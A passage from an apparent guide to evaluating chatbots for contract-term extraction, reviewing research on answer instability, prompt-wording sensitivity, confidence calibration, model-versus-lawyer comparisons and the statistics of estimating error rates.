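Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question again. They took 500 decisions of United States federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case to five paragraphs, change the names, and summarise the best arguments for each side. They then asked three models which party should win, asking each model 20 times per case at temperature 0.

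They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

OpenAI's o1 was also tested on 50 of the questions and was unstable on 14 of them. Its temperature was fixed at 1, which allows more variation, so that result isn't directly comparable with the others.

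Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that answers vary even at temperature 0 because computers round numbers, and the rounded result can depend on the order of the calculations and on which server does them. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had only weighed the arguments differently. A reader who saw just one answer from a pair would have seen competent reasoning and no sign that the conclusion could have gone the other way.

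The right-hand column shows that a stable answer may still be wrong. Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable of the three models, but it agreed with the courts barely more often than a coin toss would. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the judges had disagreed too and the models saw only summaries. The models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, much more often than with the courts, so a second chatbot's agreement is weak confirmation on a question of this kind.

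These figures don't predict how often a chatbot will change its answer about a contract. Most contract fields are far easier than a case that split an appeals court, and companies have since replaced all four models. The results are more relevant to the earliest exit date than to the notice period, because the exit date, like the court case, depends on weighing two defensible arguments.

### Rewording a question about an insurance policy

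*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of rewording, using 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In one, a policy covers damage to "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident breaks the driver's satellite navigation device. The model had to decide whether the driver was covered, based on how ordinary English speakers would understand "accessory". An earlier study had put the same scenarios to more than 1,300 people and collected about 30 answers per scenario.

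The researchers tested GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked about each scenario in nine ways, keeping the facts and the policy the same. Two versions asked whether the person was covered, one ending in "yes or no" and the other in "no or yes". A third asked whether the person was *not* covered. Four asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the person was, or was not, covered. The last two offered the answers as options A and B, in either order.

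All nine versions of the question produced the same decision in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. The totals for four of the models show how much they differed. The last column gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's probabilities could account for, using the best-fitting version of the question.

| Model | All nine versions agree | Eight agree | Seven agree | Five or six agree | Best $R^2$ |
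|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 63 | 57 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B, trained to follow instructions | 0 | 2 | 78 | 58 | 0.52 |
| Ministral 8B | 1 | 18 | 30 | 89 | 0.27 |
| Llama 1B, trained to follow instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 138 | 0.01 |

Requiring all nine versions to agree is a harsh standard, so nine out of 2,070 makes the models seem more random than they are. One version asks whether the reader disagrees that the person is not covered, and Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people also find such questions hard. GPT-4 gave the same decision in at least seven versions for 125 of the 138 scenarios. But the hardest wordings don't explain all of the inconsistency. When the researchers removed the four versions that most often produced the odd answer out, the remaining answers all agreed in only a third of cases.

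Results from the smallest models show why reversing a question is useful. When the question ended in "yes or no", Llama 1B answered that the person was covered in all 138 scenarios. Across the nine versions, its decisions split five to four in 129 scenarios. A program that always answered "yes" or "A" without reading the text would produce the same split, because "yes" means "covered" in some versions and "not covered" in others. Someone who used only the plain question might have concluded that Llama 1B tends to interpret insurance policies in favor of coverage.

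The wording of the question also affected larger models' answers. Llama 70B answered that people were covered 46 percentage points less often when asked to agree that they were *not* covered than when asked to agree that they were. As in the suggestion test, each question suggests an answer. A user who writes "we're free to leave in March, right?" does the same, probably without meaning to.

Even GPT-4's best results differed a lot from people's answers. The researchers used the human answers to help choose a probability cut-off, then used GPT-4's probabilities to predict whether most people would consider a loss covered. The predictions were right 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered".

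In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. The question drew attention to "internal source", and a bathtub is inside the house, but the policy also requires the liquid to be water. GPT-4 may have answered the narrow question and overlooked the other condition, which would be like reporting a liability cap without its carve-out. The study didn't test this explanation.

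An interpretation that most people share can still be legally wrong, and Purushothama and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Agreement with the public is a reasonable standard for a consumer insurance policy, which ordinary people have to understand, but two companies that negotiated a supply agreement may have used a word in a trade sense that most people wouldn't recognise.

### What newer models do

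Purushothama and colleagues mostly chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, because they wanted to know whether training on huge amounts of text is enough to make a model good at interpretation. Their results may therefore make current chatbots look worse than they are. The researchers also describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider that tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios with new human answers. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still didn't match people's well. *Speaking of Language* similarly reports that, in the group's results, leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than small ones but can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

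If newer chatbots give the same answer however a question is worded, rewording it will expose fewer of their mistakes. Teams will then depend more on asking for the opposing reading and on comparing the chatbots' answers with ones written by lawyers.

Stable answers can also hide disagreement among people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers tended to fall within the human range but varied less, and they leaned towards governments and companies. If people would split evenly over a clause, a chatbot might still give the same interpretation every time.

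Demir's study tests how models respond when none of the answers offered is right. It uses CaseHOLD, a test built from American court opinions. In each question, a model reads a passage that cites an earlier case and picks that case's holding (the point of law it decided) from five options. Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. Every question also had a sixth option, that none of the holdings was correct.

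Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions where no holding was correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, most often. Most of the six were current low-cost versions, and all ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so a stronger model with more time to reason might do better.

The test used court cases, but contract teams can still learn from it. Adding "or say that the contract is unclear" to a prompt is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that the chatbot will use the option. More caution can also cause errors. Jev, a specialised model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the questions with no right answer, but it also rejected all the holdings in 26% of the questions where one was correct. A team should therefore count how often a chatbot reports ambiguity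 in clear clauses as well as how often it overlooks real ambiguity.

### Calibration

Another way to find doubtful answers is to ask the chatbot how sure it is. Stated confidence is well calibrated if, of all the answers given at 95% confidence, about 95% turn out to be right. Suppose a chatbot attaches a confidence figure to 160 extractions, and the team compares them with an answer key:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Overconfidence |
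|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points |

In the top row, a user would expect five wrong answers but gets 20. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for 80 right answers out of 100 is about 71% to 87%, which excludes the expected accuracy of 95%. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each row by its number of answers. Here it is (100 × 15 + 40 × 5 + 20 × 0) / 160, or 10.6 points.

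The Brier score takes each answer separately:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated confidence, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The 100 answers in the top row score 0.183. If the chatbot had stated 80% confidence for each of them, matching the share it got right, the score would have improved to 0.160.

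Studies find that current models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average across a range of tasks, although reasoning models gave more finely graded estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models got worse Brier scores than a person would get by guessing at random and stating the true odds of being right.

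*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports how often chatbots reached a wrong conclusion about a legal case while rating their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. Meta AI did so in 31.7% of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in 6.7%. ChatGPT had the highest average confidence, at 9.4, and Perplexity the lowest, at 8.8, so choosing Perplexity because it sounded least sure would have meant more than twice as many confident errors as choosing ChatGPT. The researchers don't present the confident-error rates as a measure of calibration, because a chatbot can lower its rate just by being right more often.

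None of these tests asked for contract terms, so a team that wants to use stated confidence has to test it on its own fields. Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not show which answers are wrong. For example, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it states 80% confidence for every answer. To decide what to check first, the team needs confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. Combining results across fields can also hide miscalibration, such as when a chatbot is underconfident about governing law and overconfident about liability caps.

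When a clause is ambiguous, it may be unclear what a chatbot's stated confidence refers to. In the answer "30 May 2026, 95% confident", the 95% may be the chatbot's confidence that it found the right clause, that it counted the days correctly, or that a court would choose that reading. The field definition should either require a separate confidence figure for how a court would read the clause, or have the chatbot list the possible readings without a confidence figure.

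Disagreement between different kinds of model may be a more useful signal. Demir found that wrong citations fell by half when a generative model's answer was accepted only if a specialised decision model agreed. This left more questions for a person to review, including some that the generative model had answered correctly.

### The debate over interpretation by models

Lawyers disagree about whether models should interpret contracts at all. A widely discussed example is a 2024 opinion by federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom, which *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024) reprints with approving comments. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, and his liability insurance covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word. Newsom found no clear test in several dictionaries, then had a clerk ask ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means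 and whether installing the trampoline counted. ChatGPT replied that the installation "can be considered a part of landscaping".

Newsom argued that models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, which is evidence of how ordinary people use words. He added that models can take context into account, cost little to consult, and may be more transparent than dictionaries, whose editors choose definitions by methods few readers know. He proposed only that judges consider models alongside other tools, and he conceded that the training data leaves out speech that never reaches the internet.

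The court didn't use ChatGPT's answer. Under Alabama law, an insurance application is part of the policy, and Snell had stated on his that his work did not include building or installing recreational or playground equipment. That statement defeated his claim. ChatGPT might have been right about "landscaping", but anyone who took its "yes" to mean that Snell was covered would have been wrong, because the decisive words were in another document. An unseen amendment can mislead a contract team in the same way.

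In a 2024 article, Arbel and Hoffman argued that models could help courts read contracts. Critics replied that nobody could check whether the readings were correct, so Arbel and Hoffman tested whether models could predict hidden contract terms. The parties had negotiated each hidden term, which gave the researchers a right answer to compare with the prediction. Models found the right answer far more often than lawyers did, and the result held in more than a hundred further contracts. The predictions shifted in the direction the new wording implied when the researchers changed other terms in a contract, and accuracy fell when they withheld the contract altogether. Both results suggest that the models were using the text and not only their general knowledge of business deals.

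The experiment doesn't quite answer the question about Section 9.1, because predicting a term that the parties wrote is different from choosing between two meanings of words they left unclear. The parties may never have thought about early notice, and then there is no intended meaning to recover. The models also did much worse on unusual terms, although they still beat every group of people on them. People who pay lawyers to negotiate a contract often do so to get unusual terms.

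Other studies support the optimists. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in an earlier survey about the meaning of "vehicle" and found no statistically significant difference between its answers and theirs. Purushothama and colleagues cite work by the legal scholar Eric Martínez, in which GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases. Martínez concluded that models can track public understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues obtained similar figures but think judges should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no dependable warning when it is wrong.

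Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, object to how Newsom questioned chatbots. They argue that chatbots aren't designed to make correct statements about ordinary usage, and that a model trained on many uses of a word can't necessarily summarize them accurately. They also show that very small changes to a prompt, which a judge might make by accident, can reverse the answer. Someone with an interest in the outcome, such as a manager who hopes to leave a contract early, could keep rewording the question until the chatbot gave the desired reply.

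Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that a method of interpretation has to give consistent results and measure the right thing. They compare a single chatbot query to a survey that asks one person a question made up on the spot, since repeating it could easily give a different result. Consistency isn't enough, because a method can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. They also warn against taking persuasive writing as evidence of sound reasoning, since models can write persuasively without reasoning soundly.

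Arbel and Hoffman's experiment partly answers the second objection, at least for terms that the parties wrote themselves. The first objection is somewhat weaker if GPT-5's resistance to rewording turns out to be typical of newer models. The remaining disagreement is mostly about authority, because people expect a judge's reasoning to be legitimate as well as the decision to be right.

A contract team needs to know that a clause has two readings, so that a lawyer can decide what to do about it, but it doesn't have to settle that dispute. The two sides are fairly close on this narrower use, in which the chatbot supplies possible readings and a person chooses between them. Arbel and Hoffman suggest using models to illustrate a range of possible outcomes, and Waldon and colleagues recommend them for finding arguments that a judge has overlooked.

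### When people trust a confident answer

Court records contain many examples of people relying on chatbots without checking. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real legal authority for a point it doesn't support. Demir also describes a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking statements of law from a commercial research tool without confirming them.

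These cases concern citations in court documents, so they don't show how often a chatbot's reading of a contract harms people. Still, citing a real authority for the wrong point closely resembles a content error. Misread contracts are also harder to trace. A judge or an opposing lawyer can check a citation, but a company that misses a deadline will more likely end up in an argument about late notice, and the file may never mention where the date came from.

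Confident prose can mislead even careful readers. The examiners in the Polish study described earlier found the models' draft judgments convincing until they read the reasoning closely. When ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" matched Newsom's own impression, he wrote that he didn't want to accept it just because they agreed. Reviewers of contract answers face both risks, especially late in a long batch when nearly all the earlier answers have been right.

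A team can measure how confident wording affects its own reviewers. It might take 40 answers from earlier tests, ten of them wrong, and write two versions of each. One version states the answer flatly, and the other gives the same answer with the specific doubt, for example "30 May 2026, if notice can't be given before the anniversary". Ten reviewers then each check all 40 answers against the contracts at their normal pace. Each sees 20 answers in the confident version and 20 in the qualified one, with five wrong answers in each set. The team swaps the versions for every second reviewer.

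This gives 50 chances to catch an error in each version. If the reviewers miss 20 of the confident errors and 10 of the qualified ones, the miss rates are 40% and 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points, and the uncertainty is somewhat larger than that because the same people and answers appear repeatedly. The team should also count the right answers that reviewers reject, since qualified wording could make reviewers doubt them. If specific doubts help reviewers catch more errors without rejecting many right answers, the team can write the prompt to ask for them. A general reminder to "verify important information" is unlikely to help as much, because it appears on every answer and doesn't identify what to check.

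## Comparing the chatbot with human reviewers

People also misread documents when no chatbot is involved. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt-collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, meaning it ruled for the company because the person being sued had not responded. A major defect should have prevented the judgment in 4% of the cases, the court should have awarded less in 10%, and the company should have had to correct errors before judgment in 32%. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen requirements.

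A chatbot's error rate means little without the human error rate on the same task. A chatbot that gets 8% of notice periods wrong is less accurate than lawyers who get 2% wrong, but more accurate than hurried assistants who get 15% wrong. The comparison should be with the people who would otherwise do the work. If nobody would otherwise read a cabinet of old contracts, the chatbot's answers should be compared with having no answers.

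### What makes a comparison fair

The chatbot and the human reviewers need the same documents, including amendments, the same field definitions, and the same guidance on how much to write. A lawyer asked whether a contract allows termination for breach may answer "yes" and expect a follow-up question, while a chatbot writes a paragraph. If the answer key also requires the time allowed for fixing the breach, the lawyer loses marks for being brief.

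Human reviewers should have a realistic amount of time for each contract. Lawyers will probably do better when they can spend an unhurried afternoon on one contract than when they are on their fortieth of the week.

Graders shouldn't know whether a chatbot or a lawyer wrote an answer. Even with names removed, they can often guess from the writing style, so it helps to put every answer into the same form, such as a value followed by a quotation.

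The hardest requirement is an answer key that neither side made. When lawyers write the key, other lawyers have an advantage on debatable points because they were trained to read clauses in the same way. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) found signs of such an effect outside law, in a study where three people and five models labelled messages from educators. An expert who didn't know who had chosen each label preferred the human one 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For several labels, the people agreed with one another but the expert preferred the model's choice, so a key based on the human consensus would have marked the model wrong.

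The hidden-term experiment by Arbel and Hoffman avoided the problem because the contract's original text served as the answer key. Ordinary readers predicted the hidden term about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and law students did barely better. Experienced lawyers and models did better still, as described earlier. However, the task was to predict missing text, and people or models that do this well don't necessarily read carefully. For extraction, altered copies of contracts, suggested earlier as a guard against memorised answers, also provide a nearly neutral answer key, since whoever made the change knows the right answer before anyone reads the document.

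### "Better Call GPT"

Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues at the legal software company Onit published an early comparison on contracts, *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2023). They used ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand, replaced the parties' names, and gave the reviewers some background on each deal. The reviewers then checked each contract against a list of standards, such as "written consent is required for any public announcements". For each standard, they decided whether the contract met it and identified the wording that determined the answer.

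Senior lawyers set the answer key by majority vote. The researchers scored junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and six models against it, with separate scores for spotting an issue and for locating it in the contract. The table shows four of the models, none of which is current.

| Reviewer | F1, spotting | F1, locating | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced reviewers | 0.874 | 0.770 | 201 | $36.85 |
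| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 0.871 | 0.686 | 4.7 | $0.25 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.860 | 0.667 | 56 | $74.26 |
| GPT-4 (32k version) | 0.820 | 0.740 | 2.1 | $1.24 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.809 | 0.701 | 2.1 | $0.02 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.708 | 0.452 | 0.7 | $0.03 |

With only ten contracts, the top three scores for spotting issues are too close to rank. The drop from the second column to the third matters more for extraction, because locating an issue means finding the right words. The junior lawyers identified only 54% of the passages that the senior lawyers relied on. A chatbot that finds two-thirds of such passages does better than that, although its score sounds low on its own. Some of the omissions may be harmless, for example if a junior lawyer cited one clause where the seniors had cited two that say the same thing.

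The senior lawyers agreed with one another less than any other group. Their score on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, was 0.72, compared with 0.77 for the junior lawyers and 1 for the outsourced reviewers. Alpha tends to rise with the number of people in a group, and the paper doesn't give the group sizes, so the small gap between senior and junior lawyers may not reflect a real difference in agreement. The perfect score is odd, because people who work separately rarely agree on everything. The outsourced reviewers may have conferred, which would also help to explain why they took more than three hours per contract.

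Martin and colleagues could have shown how much the disagreement mattered by scoring each senior lawyer against an answer key made by the others. If a typical senior lawyer had reached an F1 of 0.88, the junior lawyers and the better GPT-4 model would have been close to the practical maximum. If the figure had been 0.97, both would have had much room to improve.

The paper's best-known figure, a 99.97% cost reduction, comes from comparing a junior lawyer with PaLM 2, the fastest model and the worst at locating issues. The reduction is still 99.7% with the GPT-4 version that matched the junior lawyers at locating issues. Neither figure includes the cost of checking the answers. A senior lawyer's full review cost $75.92 per contract, so a firm saves nothing if a senior lawyer redoes all of the chatbot's work.

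Martin and colleagues' data show that in 2023 the best model spotted checklist issues in ten contracts about as well as junior lawyers did. This is narrower than their conclusion that models are "superior tools" for contract review, and they worked for a company that sells such software. Onit's 2026 extraction study, by Lincoln and colleagues, compared models only with one another.

### The Vals Legal AI Report

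In February 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a larger comparison of seven kinds of legal work. Eight law firms supplied questions, documents and model answers, mostly from the sort of work they do for clients. Vals AI tested four commercial tools: CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Oliver. These run on models from companies such as OpenAI, but Vals AI did not test ChatGPT itself.

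The human side of the test was well designed. An outside company, Cognia Law, recruited "average" lawyers with suitable skills and sent them the questions as if they came from an ordinary client. The lawyers had two weeks to answer and didn't know they were in a study, so they had no reason to take unusual care.

Two of the seven tasks resemble extracting terms from contracts. In the data extraction task, participants answered 30 questions about 29 documents by quoting the relevant text and giving its location. In the document questions task, they answered 30 questions about 13 documents, including contracts and other material such as government guidance.

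| Score (%) | Lawyers | Harvey Assistant | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 71.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 64.0 |
| Document questions | 70.1 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 72.7 | 74.0 |

The report gives each extraction score a margin of about three points. These margins are single standard errors, so the 95% confidence intervals are about twice as wide. The formula behind the margins also gives 204 separate checks equal weight, whereas the score gives each question equal weight. One question probably accounts for more than half of the checks, because it asked for 40 fields from each of three credit agreements and the published percentages fit a total of 120 values. Harvey's four-point lead over the lawyers on extraction could therefore easily be due to chance, but its 25-point lead on document questions almost certainly isn't.

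That larger lead may still reflect differences in writing style more than in reading. When asked whether a contract could end for cause or breach, the lawyers correctly said that it could but left out that a party sometimes had time to fix the breach first, which all four tools mentioned. Vals AI attributes many of the lawyers' lost marks to short answers of this kind, and notes that the lawyers didn't know who would read the answers or why. The omission is a real error, because a client who relied on the short answer could end a contract too early. But a one-line instruction to include all conditions and exceptions might have removed much of the gap.

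The grading could have raised scores too. A model graded every answer, and people then reviewed the ones it failed. This review could restore good answers that the model had wrongly rejected, but it couldn't catch bad answers that the model had accepted. CoCounsel may have lost marks, however, because it puts exact quotations in footnotes and the grader saw only the main text.

All the tools did well at extracting one clearly labelled clause, such as the section headed "Assignment", but did worse when the answer was in several places. When asked for any text disclaiming warranties, no tool found all three clauses that contained it. On the question with 120 values, CoCounsel got 62% right, the lawyers 39% and Oliver 12%.

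Lawyers still outscored the tools at redlining, which means proposing or explaining changes to a contract's wording. They scored 79.7%, while the better of the two tools tested scored 59% or 65% (the report gives both figures). Lawyers also did better at research in EDGAR, scoring 70.1% against 55.2% for Oliver, the only tool that stayed in that test. The lawyers could use Google and EDGAR's own search page, and Oliver may not have had equivalent search tools.

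Companies could withdraw from any task before publication, and LexisNexis did so after Vals AI had written the report. The published scores may therefore overstate how well the tools perform as a group. At least one of the tested companies is also a customer of Vals AI.

The October 2025 sequel, Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, did include ChatGPT, but it did not test extraction. Its 200 questions were about American law rather than the contents of a document, so ChatGPT's 80% for accuracy does not measure how well it reads contracts. The sequel improved the grading by having at least two lawyers or law librarians mark each answer without knowing who had written it, and a third person check every score of zero.

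### Comparisons since then

No published study from 2026 seems to compare lawyers with current general chatbots on contract extraction. The nearest tests concern other work with contracts. In a study that Stanford University (2026) reported in June, law professors answered 40 questions that students might ask about contract law, then judged one another's answers and those of AI systems without knowing the source. The AI systems did about as well as the best professor.

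In an earlier test of contract drafting, lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time, according to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). The best lawyer reached 70% and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, a difference of one reliable draft across 30 tasks.

The most relevant recent figures come from Harvey, a company that sells an extraction tool. *Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) describes how Harvey compared its tool with transactional lawyers on more than 4,000 data points, with 22 to 37 questions for each type of contract. The tool and the lawyers did about equally well. Lawyers who used the tool did at least 5% better than either the tool or lawyers alone.

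Harvey's own staff settled the answer key. They decided which answer was right when a lawyer and the tool disagreed, but checked only a sample of the answers on which the two agreed. If both made the same mistake and the sample missed it, the key counted that mistake as correct. This could favour lawyers who used the tool, since they are likely to repeat some of its mistakes.

### Lawyers working with a chatbot

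A person usually works with the chatbot's answer, and the result can be better or worse than either would produce alone. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomised trial of this arrangement in legal analysis. Students with access to GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly. A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave students either Vincent AI or o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that these tools significantly improved quality as well as speed.

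Both trials used general legal tasks. The study by Worledge and colleagues is closer to contract extraction because its participants searched long files for specific facts. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 debt-collection cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The case files averaged about 55 pages. The students checked seven requirements, such as whether sworn evidence supported the date of the last payment. In half of the reviews, students could see an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement.

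The assistant, built on GPT-4.1, first picked out quotations and tables. Software then searched the original file for each one, replaced those it found with the exact text, and discarded the rest. The model wrote its recommendation only after this step. Students could open the page with the passage highlighted.

Averaged over the seven requirements, students working alone were right 88.4% of the time, the assistant alone 92.7%, and students with the assistant 93.7%. The assistant cut the students' errors by almost half, and assisted students were 26% faster than those working alone. But they were only about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On one requirement, whether the company had asked for more money than it first claimed, students with the assistant did slightly worse than the assistant alone.

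Most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. The reviews without the assistant covered 89 real defects. Based on the published rates, students working alone missed 22 of these and raised about 145 false alarms, while students with the assistant missed 14 defects and raised about 77 false alarms. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

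The results may not apply to lawyers reviewing contracts. The students were new to this work, and they had a written list of exactly what to check. Other law students, three per case, produced the answer key, and they agreed only moderately on some requirements.

How software presents its findings also seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the document cut the students' time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time and brought no other improvement. This is a reason for contract software to show the reviewer the clause itself beside the extracted value.

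### Which errors a reviewer will catch

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reduces good use of a legal AI tool to two rates: how often the reviewer accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The second rate depends on whether the reviewer would have made the same mistake.

Suppose a chatbot gets 40 of 400 fields wrong, and a reviewer working alone would get 48 (12%) wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the reviewer would also misread about 5 of the chatbot's 40 and could catch the other 35. If both tend to misread the same difficult clauses, the reviewer might misread 25 of the 40 and catch only 15, even though the individual error rates are the same.

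Lawyers and the models made some different kinds of errors. De la Roche reports that people make unpredictable slips, such as swapping buyer and seller or missing a key phrase, which don't recur throughout a lawyer's work. The models' errors were more regular. When a side letter referred to a main agreement they hadn't seen, the models sometimes made plausible claims about what that agreement said, whereas lawyers noted that the information was missing. The models could also be too literal, answering that a lease required "consent and notice" when the lawyers said only "consent".

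"Better Call GPT" also gives examples of early models misreporting what a contract says. One standard required immediate written notice of a data breach, but the contract only required a party to "promptly notify" the other. PaLM 2 answered that the contract required immediate written notice, repeating the standard instead of the clause. In another contract, Claude 2.1 reported that all publicity needed written consent and overlooked an exception for customer lists. A reviewer who reads the whole clause can catch both errors.

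People and models also make some of the same errors. One question in the Vals report asked how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, at a deposition, where a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath outside court. Page 2 of the transcript lists three lawyers for her and two for the company, but on page 14 the company's lawyers say they represent her too. The lawyers who were given this question answered three, and only Vincent AI found all five. Someone checking the answer "three" would probably open page 2, count three names and approve it. The same mistake can happen with contracts when a later clause or an amendment changes an answer that looked complete.

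Williams argues that reviewers would have to redo the work to find omissions, because nothing in the output points to what is absent. Some evidence suggests that people do no worse on omissions than on other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a test in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages. Physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. But they may have known from experience what such a message should contain, while a contract reviewer has no such expectation about an unusual carve-out.

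A team can measure how often the chatbot and its reviewers get the same fields wrong by having reviewers fill in some fields from its own contracts without seeing the chatbot's answers. It then counts the fields where both are wrong and, separately, those where both give the same wrong answer. If the correct term is ninety days but the chatbot answers sixty and the reviewer thirty, the disagreement will prompt someone to check the contract. If both answer sixty because they missed an amendment, the error will go unnoticed.

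## Deciding how much human checking to keep

A team can decide how much checking to pay for once it knows how often a chatbot gets a field wrong and how many of those errors its own reviewers catch. It can accept the answers unread, spot-check a random sample, or have a person review every answer. The team has to decide this separately for each field, because a chatbot may be dependable on governing law but not on liability caps.

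A spot check shows whether the error rate is still acceptable, but it corrects only the answers that reviewers read. If 2% of 5,000 notice periods are wrong and reviewers check 100 of the 5,000, they will find about two errors and leave about 98 in place.

### What a test without errors shows

Suppose a chatbot gives the right governing law for all 100 contracts in a test. Its true error rate could still be about 3%, because a chatbot with that rate would get through 100 contracts without a mistake about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$). With 95% confidence, the highest error rate *p* that fits *n* answers without an error is the solution of

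$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table gives this upper limit for several sample sizes, and for samples with one or two errors.

| Answers checked | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The usual textbook formula for a margin of error wrongly gives a margin of zero when a test has no errors, because it multiplies the error rate by the success rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula also gives margins that are too narrow for small tests in general. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and standard statistical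 software can calculate both.

The sample relevant to a particular error can be much smaller than the whole test. Tekin points out that only 19 of the 102 contracts in CUAD's test set lack a governing-law clause. Only those 19 can show how often a model invents one. The old model in that study invented none, but the Wilson interval for its error rate still extends to 16.8%.

### Answers from the same contract

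The limits in the table assume that every answer is independent. That is often reasonable for a single field, since each contract supplies one answer. The assumption fails when a team pools several fields, because one bad scan or overlooked amendment can make a dozen answers wrong at once. Answers from contracts that share a template aren't independent either. A chatbot that misreads the template's notice clause will probably misread it in every copy, so the team may learn little more from checking 100 copies than from checking one.

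A common correction converts the number of answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers and *m* is the average number per contract. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if errors in the same contract are unrelated, and 1 if each contract's answers are either all right or all wrong. The formula follows from a more general one that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for test questions that come in groups.

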